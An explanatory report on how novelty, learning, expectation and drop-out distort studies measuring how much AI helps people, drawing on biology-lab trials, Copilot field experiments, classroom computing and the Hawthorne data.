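# Novelty effects and drop-out in studies of how much AI helps people

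## What is an uplift study, and why might its result depend on time?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to artificial intelligence changes what people can do. Researchers give AI to some people, or allow it for some pieces of work, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. Economists and employers use such studies to estimate whether chatbots and coding assistants make workers more productive. AI companies and governments use them to assess dangers, such as whether a chatbot would help an untrained person produce a virus. Most of the studies last hours or weeks, but they inform decisions about months and years of use. People may work harder with a tool because it is new, or they may need months to find out what it is good for, and some drop out before researchers have measured anything. Any of these can make the measured benefit differ from the lasting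 one, some by raising it and others by lowering it.

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to AI causes, compared with the same work done without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because it suggests improvement, while some studies find no gain. Organisations also use it in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. In the broad sense, which covers both productivity and misuse, uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

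### Assigning people and assigning tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 that shows the basic design of an uplift study. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm, which had the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and 76 to the control arm, which had the internet alone. One task was to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth. 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, an estimated uplift of 13.5 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Four people in the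 AI arm and five in the control arm completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

Random assignment spreads the more motivated or technically minded volunteers across both groups. If volunteers had chosen their own group, more of these people might have picked AI, and their success would have looked like an effect of the AI.

Researchers can also assign tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code is public. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial. The programmers listed jobs that needed doing in their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided,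 job by job, whether they could use AI, and they completed 246 jobs in all. The quantity of interest was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The estimate was +19%. With the tools of early 2025, permission to use AI made these programmers slower, which is negative uplift.

When researchers assign tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI, they compare each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people add little noise and a small group can be enough. But everyone moves back and forth between the two conditions, which makes it hard to study effects over time. A programmer can use whatever they learn from an AI system on Monday in Tuesday's unaided job, and the study cannot show how months with AI, or months without it, would change the same person. Assigning each person to a single condition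 avoids this mixing. It also requires more participants, and METR (2026), comparing the two designs after a later experiment, noted that it makes more people refuse to take part because they might have to go without AI.

Both designs depend on the researchers seeing the outcome for every person or task they assigned. When chance alone decides who gets AI, only two things besides AI can explain a difference in results. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* identifies them, for medicine, as accidental differences between the arms and systematic loss of data. A larger trial shrinks the accidental differences but doesn't correct for lost data.

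Suppose AI makes no difference to how long a job takes. Each arm of the study has 100 people, half of whom need two hours and half four, so both arms average three hours. Now suppose 25 of the slow workers in the control arm give up because the job is tedious without help, while everyone in the AI arm finishes. The 75 people left in the control arm average two hours and forty minutes, so anyone who compares only the finishers will wrongly conclude that AI makes the job take an eighth longer.

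This loss of outcomes after assignment is called attrition, or drop-out. Attrition is differential when the arms lose different numbers or kinds of people or tasks. For example, if struggling members of the control arm leave, those who remain perform better on average, which makes AI look less useful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this example but mistakenly describes the result as an inflated AI effect.

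### Three kinds of validity

A trial can mislead in several ways. Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the difference seen in the study. External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other people, settings and times. Construct validity concerns whether the researchers measured what they cared about. METR (2026) faced a problem of construct validity when it surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, and chose to ask about the value of their work instead of its speed. The two can diverge when AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a small fraction of the time it would take by hand, but if the dashboard was never worth building by hand, the gain in value may be small.

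Attrition threatens internal validity because, once people drop out, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable. Learning effects are lasting changes in benefit as users find out how and when to use a tool. They mainly affect external validity, because a result that is correct for beginners may not hold for the same people a year later.

Novelty effects, which are temporary changes in effort, interest or performance caused by a tool being new, are harder to classify. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists them under internal validity, next to the Hawthorne effect (people behaving differently because someone is observing them), and lists short duration separately under external validity. There is a good case for listing novelty effects under external validity too. If excitement about a new tool makes people work harder, then access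 to AI did cause the extra output, and the trial measured it correctly for the weeks it covered. The mistake is to use a result from the first week to predict the second year. Novelty is a problem for internal validity only if someone wants to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the user's enthusiasm.

### Three quantities that short studies confuse

People disagree about how time affects uplift partly because they use the word "uplift" for three different quantities. The effect on first use is the benefit during a person's first hours or days with a tool. The steady-state effect is the benefit once novelty has passed and learning has levelled off, with the AI model held fixed. The effect for a trained and motivated user is the benefit to someone who knows the tool well and wants the result badly enough to persist.

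A simple sum relates first use to the steady state. Let U(t) be the uplift after a time t of use:

U(t) = U* + N(t) − L(t)

Here U* is the steady-state effect, N(t) is the temporary boost from novelty, and L(t) is the benefit that users have not yet learned to obtain. Both N and L shrink towards zero over time. A short trial overstates the steady state when N is larger than L and understates it when L is larger. The two can also cancel for a while, so both may be present even if the measured effect stays flat for a few weeks. N may even be negative if people waste time playing with a new tool. The sum does not include the effect for a trained and motivated user, which may be well above the level where ordinary users settle.

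In practice nobody observes U* in pure form, because the models change during a study. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm access to them as they came out.

An employer deciding whether to pay for licences needs to know the steady-state effect on its own staff. The effect on first use matters to the employer mostly as part of the cost of the changeover. An economist studying AI's effect on national productivity also needs the steady-state effect, but averaged over the whole workforce, including people who have the tool and hardly use it.

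A safety evaluator needs to know how much AI helps a trained and motivated user, because someone who means to do harm can practise for months and the average volunteer is a poor guide to that person. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues more generally that uplift is not well defined until researchers have written down a risk model that specifies the actor, his goals and his resources. Most of the specialists whose views *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) reports thought that participants in studies of a model's maximal capability should have training in AI tools or already know them.

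The laboratory trial only partly met that standard. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before assignment, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although photographs of a failing experiment are an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated what more proficient novices could do, and they warn against reading their figures as a worst case. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which gives no support to the idea that more hours with the tool would have been enough. This evidence is weak, however, because the range of uncertainty is wide and participants chose how much to use the models.

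### Whose results to count

Some people in a trial's AI arm don't use the AI, and some in either arm drop out. Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI or stayed to the end. Per-protocol analysis compares only those who followed the study's rules. *Why intention-to-treat matters* treats the two as answers to different questions, which in medicine are the effect of prescribing a treatment and the effect among patients who keep to it. For AI at work, the corresponding questions are what happens when a firm offers the tool and what happens among people who use it as intended. The 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues found is the effect of allowing programmers to use AI, which they didn't always do. In the screen recordings the researchers labelled, programmers used no AI in about 16% of the cases where they could have.

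McCoy (2017), in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials*, recommends the intention-to-treat comparison because it preserves the benefits of randomisation, which other methods cannot take for granted. The cell-culture task shows how much can turn on the choice:

| Analysis | AI arm | Control arm | Gap | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned (153 people) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 0.059 |
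| Per-protocol (128 people) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The per-protocol group is the 64 people in each arm who met the requirement to attend roughly nine in ten sessions. The benefit is statistically significant (a P value below 0.05) in this group but not among all participants. This is because the attendance rule removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and only two of those removed from each arm had grown their cells successfully. Removing people who mostly failed raises both success rates by a similar proportion, so the ratio between the arms hardly changes (from 1.25 to 1.28) while the gap in percentage points widens.

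Here the two arms lost almost the same number of people, but the reasons for leaving can still differ. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning medical trials, warns that excluding people who broke the rules is most likely to cause bias when the frequency of rule-breaking, or the reasons for it, differ between the arms. Per-protocol figures, which exclude those people, may therefore compare different sorts of people: those who persist with AI and those who persist without it. A safety evaluator has a particular reason to want these figures, since a determined attacker does not skip sessions. Recruiting committed participants and training them before assignment comes closer to measuring the effect of AI on determined people, without that risk of bias.

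A weakness of intention-to-treat analysis is that it needs an outcome for every participant. In the laboratory, someone who dropped out in the third week without growing the cells can reasonably count as a failure, but a programmer who abandons a job leaves no completion time to average. The researchers then have to estimate the missing time, and according to the same guideline, such estimates avoid bias only under strong assumptions about the missing data.

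### The dispute about time

Some researchers expect short studies to overstate how much AI helps. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 23 studies of programming and finds an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much results typically vary). The gains tended to be larger in controlled experiments than in companies and open-source projects. Early gains wearing off could explain this difference, but so could the tidier tasks that controlled experiments tend to use.

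Others expect short studies to miss most of the value. One of the senior researchers on the laboratory trial argued in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for complete novices but possibly much more for the same people after six months. The evidence so far is less encouraging. Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor that most of their programmers used. In the laboratory trial, participants in the AI arm became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced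 that AI would have helped them. The AI arm's change looks more like disappointment than learning, though opinions about a tool don't measure performance.

A third view is that who takes part matters more than how long they stay. In the experiment that METR began in August 2025, between 30% and 50% of the programmers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to join. Unlike attrition, this selection happens before assignment, so the comparison remains fair for the people and tasks still in the study. But it leaves out the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true benefit. A longer trial would not bring the missing programmers back, and might deter more by asking them to go without AI for longer. METR's proposed remedies included shorter and more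 intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

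## How can a novelty effect be told apart from learning, expectation and better tools?

People change how they work when they get a new tool, often before they know how to use it. Someone with a new AI assistant may work extra hours out of curiosity, or take more care because researchers are running training sessions and asking for weekly feedback. Both raise output for a while. They may also spend a morning trying the assistant on things unrelated to their work and get less done than usual. These effects fade as the tool becomes familiar, so novelty can raise or lower an early measurement of uplift.

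Software companies face the same problem when they test new features on their users. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, distinguish novelty, the fading desire to use new technology, from primacy, the growing engagement of people who have adopted it. Primacy is close to what this field calls a learning effect, but a person can use a tool more every week without getting any more done.

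### A model of benefit over time

The formula U(t) = U* + N(t) − L(t) does not specify how fast the novelty boost N(t) and the unlearned benefit L(t) fade. If each shrinks by a constant proportion every week, uplift after t weeks of use is

U(t) = U* + N e^(−t/a) − G e^(−t/b)

U* is the steady-state effect, N is the first-day size of the novelty boost, and G is the first-day size of the learning gap, which is the benefit people have not yet learned to get. The constants a and b are the numbers of weeks the novelty boost and the learning gap, respectively, take to shrink to about 37% of their first-day sizes.

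In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI eventually adds 20 points to a score, a is two weeks and b is six weeks. The table shows three groups of users who differ only in how excited they are at the start and how much they have to learn.

| Weeks of use | Mostly novelty (N = 25, G = 5) | Mostly learning (N = 5, G = 25) | Equal parts (N = 15, G = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
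| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| 12 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| 26 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A trial that measured performance on the first day would show a benefit of 40 points for the excited users and zero for those with much to learn, although the tool is eventually equally useful to both. Averaging the results over the first four weeks doesn't help much, since the benefits would still be 27 and 4 points.

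The last column is the hardest to interpret from a short study. The first-day figure happens to match the eventual benefit, but the benefit then drops for about three weeks, because novelty fades faster than skill builds up, and takes months to recover. Researchers who stopped after four weeks would have seen it fall from 20 points to 14 and might reasonably expect it to keep falling. An early decline suggests that a temporary effect has worn off, but it doesn't reliably show where the benefit will settle.

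A single measurement cannot separate the parts, because on the first day it gives only the total U* + N − G. Repeated measurements help, but the curve has five unknowns and real data are noisy. If novelty fades at the same rate as people learn, the two temporary terms merge into (N − G)e^(−t/a), and no amount of output data can separate them. Researchers would then need another measure, such as hours worked or scores on a test of skill with the tool.

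The distinction between novelty and learning matters to an employer deciding whether to pay for training, because training can help workers who haven't learned to use an AI tool but doesn't stop their curiosity from fading.

### Computers in the classroom

Education researchers argued about novelty long before chatbots. In 1983 Richard Clark claimed that no medium of instruction, including computers, improves learning by itself. He compared media to the truck that delivers groceries, which doesn't change anyone's nutrition. As Kozma explained in *Will Media Influence Learning?* (1994), Clark credited any advantage of a medium to the teaching method or content that came with it. Clark also suspected that students put more effort into a medium that is new to them, and that the resulting advantage shrinks as they get used to it.

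If he was right about effort, longer studies should find smaller gains. James Kulik, Robert Bangert and George Williams had the data to check this in a 1983 review, which Anzalone and Conrad reprinted in *Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills* (1984). They pooled 51 evaluations of computer-based teaching in American grades 6 to 12. Across the 48 that had final examination results, students taught partly by computer scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than students in conventional classes, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. The gain was larger in shorter studies:

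| Length of study | Number of studies | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks or less | 8 | 0.56 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 16 | 0.30 |
| More than 8 weeks | 18 | 0.20 |

Fading novelty would produce this pattern, but the estimates are imprecise. The average for the shortest studies has a standard error of 0.26, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1. The gap between the shortest and longest groups is 0.36, only about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Kulik, Bangert and Williams themselves called the link with study length borderline (a correlation of 0.29, with P below 0.10).

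The table also compares different classes, and nobody tracked whether a single class's advantage shrank over time. Short studies may have found larger gains because some covered a single unit in a week or two, and it is easier to write a computer lesson that closely matches a test on one unit than on a whole semester. Better tools could also explain the difference. The ten studies published between 1975 and 1979 found an average gain of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for earlier studies, and the reviewers thought that schools had become better at using the technology. A short study that was also recent would therefore tend to show a larger gain regardless of its length.

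Kulik, Kulik and Cohen's *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (1980), an earlier review of 59 college-level evaluations, found little relationship between the design of the experiments and their results. Together, the two reviews make Clark's suspicion about novelty reasonable but are far from proving it.

### What people expect from AI

An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour or ratings caused by what people believe AI will do for them. A novelty effect fades by definition, but an expectancy effect can last as long as the belief does. If experience corrects the belief, the expectancy effect also fades and looks the same as a novelty effect on a graph of output.

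Drug trials deal with expectations by giving the control group a dummy pill, so nobody knows who has the real treatment. This rarely works with AI, because people notice whether they are talking to a chatbot. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed could suggest only partial remedies, such as not telling graders which group produced each piece of work. For Paskov and colleagues, the main question is how to interpret expectation, which researchers can regard as a distortion to be minimised or as part of how people really use AI. An employer may want an estimate that includes the effect of staff's beliefs, but someone comparing two models tested on different groups of people needs to exclude that effect.

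People in the control arm also have expectations, because they know they are working without AI. Some may be disappointed and try less hard, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Others may work harder to show that they can manage without it, which makes AI look less useful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists these reactions as resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry. Either can produce a false trend over time. If the control arm tries less hard for two weeks and then recovers, measured uplift will fall even though nothing has changed among the people with AI. Researchers can check for disappointment if they recorded everyone's output before assignment, because a disappointed control arm should drop below its own earlier level.

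Several experiments have isolated expectation by telling people they were using an AI system that did not exist. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, recruited 66 people for a task in which a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second and they chose which of two letters it had been. The researchers put electrodes on participants' fingers and told them that an AI system would use the readings to adjust the pace of the task to their stress, but the pace was random throughout. Each participant did 200 rounds with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off, and about half did the "on" rounds first.

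The AI was imaginary, but people responded about 1% faster when they thought it was on (604 milliseconds on average, against 611) and were right slightly more often (90.07% of the time, against 89.35%). Averaged over their guesses before and after the task, they credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers in 200, when the real difference was between one and two.

Practice affected people's speed more than the imaginary AI did. Average response time fell from 619 milliseconds in the first half of the session to 596 in the second, more than three times the difference between "on" and "off". If everyone had done the "off" rounds first, this improvement would have looked like a large benefit of AI.

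Belief may not have caused even the 1%. When the experimenters revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 people whose data they kept said they had fully believed in the system, and the difference in speed did not depend on their answers. If expectation were responsible, the doubters should have gained less. But people may be reluctant to admit that they were fooled, so these answers are not a good record of what they believed during the task.

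The experiment also suggests that researchers cannot remove high expectations with a warning. Kloft's team told about half of the participants that the system had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress, but these people still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, some had to pass a comprehension test on the discouraging description. Their predicted scores became neutral, but they still expected to be faster and to perform better overall. Trying the system lowered expectations more than the warning did. In the laboratory, where the median task time was about 17 minutes, the average speed rating fell from 62 before the task to 55 after it, on a scale where 50 meant no difference. At least part of an expectancy effect may therefore fade quickly and be mistaken for a novelty effect.

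Other experiments of this kind have found less. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles that an AI system had supposedly chosen for them by analysing their webcam image. They rated their performance more highly, but made no fewer errors. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In some rounds, they told the students that AI was smoothing the cursor's movement or adjusting it to signals from the body. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy, workload and ratings of the mouse did not change. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a gain of 1%.

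On this evidence, belief in AI reliably raises people's predictions of their performance, sometimes raises their later ratings of it, and barely affects measured performance. Expectation is therefore a serious problem for studies that ask people how much AI helped them, but probably a small one for studies that time people on short tasks. Trials lasting weeks are harder to judge because belief may affect how long people persist. Someone who believes in an AI assistant may keep going with a failing laboratory experiment that a sceptic would abandon, whereas a task like clicking on targets leaves little room for persistence.

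### The Hawthorne experiments

The best-known claim about the effect of researchers' attention comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory outside Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils. According to many textbooks, output rose after every change, even a return to poor light, because the workers were responding to the attention. The term "Hawthorne effect" comes from this account.

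The original data went unanalysed for more than eighty years, and experts thought they no longer existed. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and they did not show the textbook pattern. The engineers always changed the lights on a Monday, after the factory's day off. Output jumped on Mondays after very low Saturdays, and it jumped just as much when nobody had touched the lights. Output also fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, but the loss of attention may not have been the reason. In a later summer, output fell in all three rooms, including two that had left the experiment long before.

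A weaker effect may still have existed. After adjusting for weather, holidays, the day of the week and long-run trends, Levitt and List found output 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. The difference disappeared when they used finer controls for time, so output did not jump in the months when experiments started or stopped. They leave open whether attention had a slow effect or output in the one room that stayed in the experiment was rising for another reason. Workers also responded a little more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers announced, than to changes in daylight, but a typical change in artificial light moved output by less than 1%.

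In an uplift study the researchers usually observe both arms, so any general effect of being watched should largely cancel out. This effect biases the comparison when the AI arm gets more attention, for example through training sessions, help with software or regular interviews about the new tool. The simplest protection is to give the control arm equally long sessions on its own tools.

### Time since first use and calendar time

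Because the Hawthorne engineers only ever changed the lights on Mondays, comparing the days before and after a change could not distinguish the effect of the light from the effect of the day. A study that follows a single group of AI users has the same weakness. When everyone starts on the same date, time since first use and calendar time move forward together:

calendar date = start date + time since first use

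Suppose a group starts using an AI assistant on 1 January, and its uplift is 30 points in the first week and 20 in the ninth. The novelty may have worn off, a February update may have made the model worse at the job, or the firm's work in March may be of a kind where AI helps less. Similarly, a rise from 20 to 30 could come from learning or from a better model. No statistical method can distinguish between these explanations using only this group's results, because each fits the numbers equally well.

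Changes to the model are a practical worry, and developers often make them unannounced. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study when a model that had been willing to run code and install software began to refuse more often. The model's name was the same, but the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product.

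A control arm observed over the same weeks lets researchers subtract out changes that affect both arms equally, such as a slowdown in August. It doesn't remove the effects of model updates, which reach only the people with AI, or of changes in the work that make AI more or less useful.

Staggered starts can separate time since first use from calendar time. Researchers choose at random who gets AI in the first week and who waits until the ninth, and they keep a third group without it. In the ninth week, the early and late starters are using the same model on the same date and differ only in experience. Continuing the example, there are several possible results for the late starters:

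| Late starters' uplift in week 9 | Early starters' uplift in week 9 | Explanation of the early starters' fall from 30 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | Experience: novelty has worn off faster than skill has grown |
| 20 | 20 | Calendar time: the model or the work has changed |
| 25 | 20 | Both, with 5 points from each |

Reading the results this way assumes that the effects of experience and calendar time simply add up, and that the late starters are still beginners in the ninth week. Some will have used a chatbot at home by then, or picked up tips and complaints from colleagues who started early, and the comparison will then understate the effect of experience. Companies could often run such a study cheaply. One of the researchers interviewed pointed out that firms tend to introduce new technology in phases anyway, because they can't give it to everybody at once. The order must not depend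 on enthusiasm, however, because if the keenest department goes first, early and late starters will differ in enthusiasm as well as experience.

Fixing the model version for the whole study deals with updates more directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this, but researchers need the developer's cooperation. They also have to keep the surrounding software fixed, since changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or plug-ins can alter results as much as a new model. A fixed version doesn't remove seasonal changes in the work, and it may create another trend if participants lose interest in an ageing tool after hearing about better ones.

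### How Google measured user learning

Google has used both a form of staggered start and a withdrawal period, on a scale that no AI trial has matched. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people who see many poor advertisements in search results gradually learn to ignore them. They first tried a long, ordinary experiment in which one group of users saw the new version of the page and another saw the old. This failed because the slow change in behaviour was much smaller than the immediate effect of the new page, and the immediate effect shifted with the seasons and with other updates. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

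They solved this by continuing to measure after the experiment ended. In this "post-period", both groups of users see the same page, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced earlier.

But researchers have to wait months for the answer. To get daily results, the team ran a second experiment alongside the first, showing the new page to a new random set of users each day. These users had spent nearly all their time with the old page. Comparing them with the users who had seen the new page throughout shows how much behaviour had changed by that date, since both groups saw the same page on the same day.

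Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, the shape that the model of uplift assumes. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. A short experiment might have favoured more ads, because the extra clicks come at once while users' irritation builds up slowly.

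For a trial of AI, the equivalent of Google's post-period is to give everyone the same AI system at the end and compare experienced users with beginners. In terms of the model, after t weeks the difference between them is

U(t) − U(0) = G(1 − e^(−t/b)) − N(1 − e^(−t/a))

The comparison removes the steady-state effect U* and leaves only the net effect of experience. With the invented numbers used earlier, after eight weeks of experience the "mostly novelty" group is 21 points worse than beginners and the "mostly learning" group is about 14 points better. A result near zero could mean that neither novelty nor learning occurred, or that they offset each other.

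Researchers can test whether AI has changed people's unaided skill by having everyone work without it, then comparing those who had used it for two months with those who never had it. Giving the tool back after a break could help to separate novelty from learning, assuming that a few weeks without it revives curiosity but does not erase skill. A brief jump in output when the tool returns would then point to novelty.

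Sadeghi and colleagues estimate user learning at Microsoft without running a second experiment. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group over a period with the change in another group over the same period. The method assumes that, without user learning, the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. In a trial of AI, a model update would break that assumption.

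Google's designs are hard to copy with few people. The uplift studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants, and dividing 110 people among early starters, late starters and a control arm leaves fewer than 40 in each. Google could also draw new users every day from a very large pool, and one day of different ads changes a person's habits very little. But someone may stop being a beginner after a day with a chatbot, so each new comparison with beginners needs new people.

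## Do short experiments find larger gains than months of ordinary work?

Most claims about how AI's benefit changes with time come from comparing separate studies. When a short experiment finds a large gain and a study lasting months finds a smaller one, readers may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the novelty wore off. Programming is the best field for checking this explanation because researchers have studied one tool, GitHub Copilot, over periods from about an hour to most of a year. The original Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed.

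### One task, timed once

The usual starting point is an experiment from May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers on Upwork to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot, after a one-minute introductory video, and 50 to work without it. They timed each participant from opening a copy of the project to the first submission that passed all twelve automatic tests. The fee fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

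In each arm, 35 people completed the task and the survey, which is 78% of the Copilot arm and 70% of the control arm. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 21% to 89%. The averages leave out the other 25 people, 10 in the Copilot arm and 15 in the control arm. If those who gave up were mostly slow workers, the control arm lost more of them, so the experiment probably understated how much time Copilot saved.

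It isn't clear that novelty inflated the result. Few participants can have had much practice with Copilot, which was not yet on general release, and inexperience would have made the gain smaller. Paying for speed also gave both groups a strong reason to hurry, so curiosity was less likely to raise effort in the Copilot group alone. Participants' own estimates don't show whether novelty mattered, because those who had used Copilot put the gain at 35% on average, and so did the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration.

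According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain. The largest field experiment of these studies took place inside three companies.

### Months of work at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own programmers. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a random group and withheld it from the rest, while the manufacturer invited everyone but randomised the dates. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (batches of changes submitted for colleagues to review) each programmer completed per week. Across 4,867 programmers, using Copilot raised this number by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points,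 so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

This 26% measures extra output, while the 56% from the Upwork experiment measures time saved, so the two can't be compared directly. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do 126% more tasks in the same hours, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 2.26. Completing 26% more pull requests in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each. *Vibe Coding* describes the field result as roughly half of the earlier one, which makes the two look closer than they are. But both estimates are imprecise. The gap between time savings of 56% and 21% is about 1.9 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time even if the true effects were equal.

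Nor is novelty needed to explain the gap. The Upwork participants spent their whole session on one small program, whereas a pull request at a company also involves reading old code, talking to colleagues and testing. If Copilot shortens a share s of the work by a proportion r and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by

1 ÷ (1 − s × r) − 1

If Copilot cuts the time for tasks like writing the web server by 55.8% and saves no time on other work, a 26% gain in output requires such tasks to make up about 37% of the work behind a pull request. With that share, Copilot could produce both results and still be as useful after a year as in the first hour.

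The 26% also applies only to programmers who took up the offer of Copilot, and many didn't. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023, more than five months into the experiment, brought the share to 42.5%. Programmers in the control group then began asking for Copilot, and Microsoft gave it to them in April. Accenture did the same for its control group in December 2023. Comparing the groups no longer measured Copilot's effect once both could use it, so Cui and colleagues ended their intention-to-treat analysis just before the control groups took up Copilot in large numbers, after 29 weeks at Microsoft and 21 at Accenture.

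| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers enrolled | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Dates of experiment | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Weeks in intention-to-treat analysis | 29 | 21 | Not included |
| Effect of the offer on pull requests (standard error) | +3.9% (3.8) | +9.4% (9.7) | Not included |
| Effect on users in the same weeks (standard error) | +22.2% (22.0) | +18.7% (19.0) | Not included |

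None of these four estimates is distinguishable from zero. The last two rows are related by a simple calculation:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ increase in the share of programmers using Copilot

At Microsoft, the two estimates imply that the offer raised the share of people using Copilot by only about 18 percentage points, averaged over the 29 weeks. Much of the difference between the 4% effect of the offer and the Upwork result is due to how few people were using the tool, so the comparison doesn't show that nearly all the benefit disappeared within months.

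Slow take-up also makes the Microsoft trial a weaker test of lasting benefit than its length suggests. Many of its Copilot users signed up after the February reminders and had used the tool for six weeks or less when the comparison ended. At the manufacturer, some teams got access only six weeks before others.

Cui and colleagues compared each person's first three months of use with their later use to see whether the gain changed with experience. Using the random assignment, they estimated a gain in pull requests of about 32% in both periods, but with standard errors of 18 and 22 points, they could have missed a large rise or fall. A more precise difference-in-differences comparison, which does not depend on random assignment, gave a gain of 2% in the first three months and 11% afterwards. This rise is the opposite of what a fading novelty effect would produce, although Copilot probably received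 updates in the meantime.

The companies' results are hard to compare even with each other. Before the trials, programmers at Accenture completed about 0.13 pull requests a week and those at Microsoft about 0.86, partly because changes at Accenture go into clients' live systems and need more rounds of review. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who kept their jobs, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points.

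### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people develop software together, for up to 30 weeks after they adopted an AI tool. The programmers chose when to adopt. The researchers matched each of them with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, and compared how much each programmer's output had changed from its previous level.

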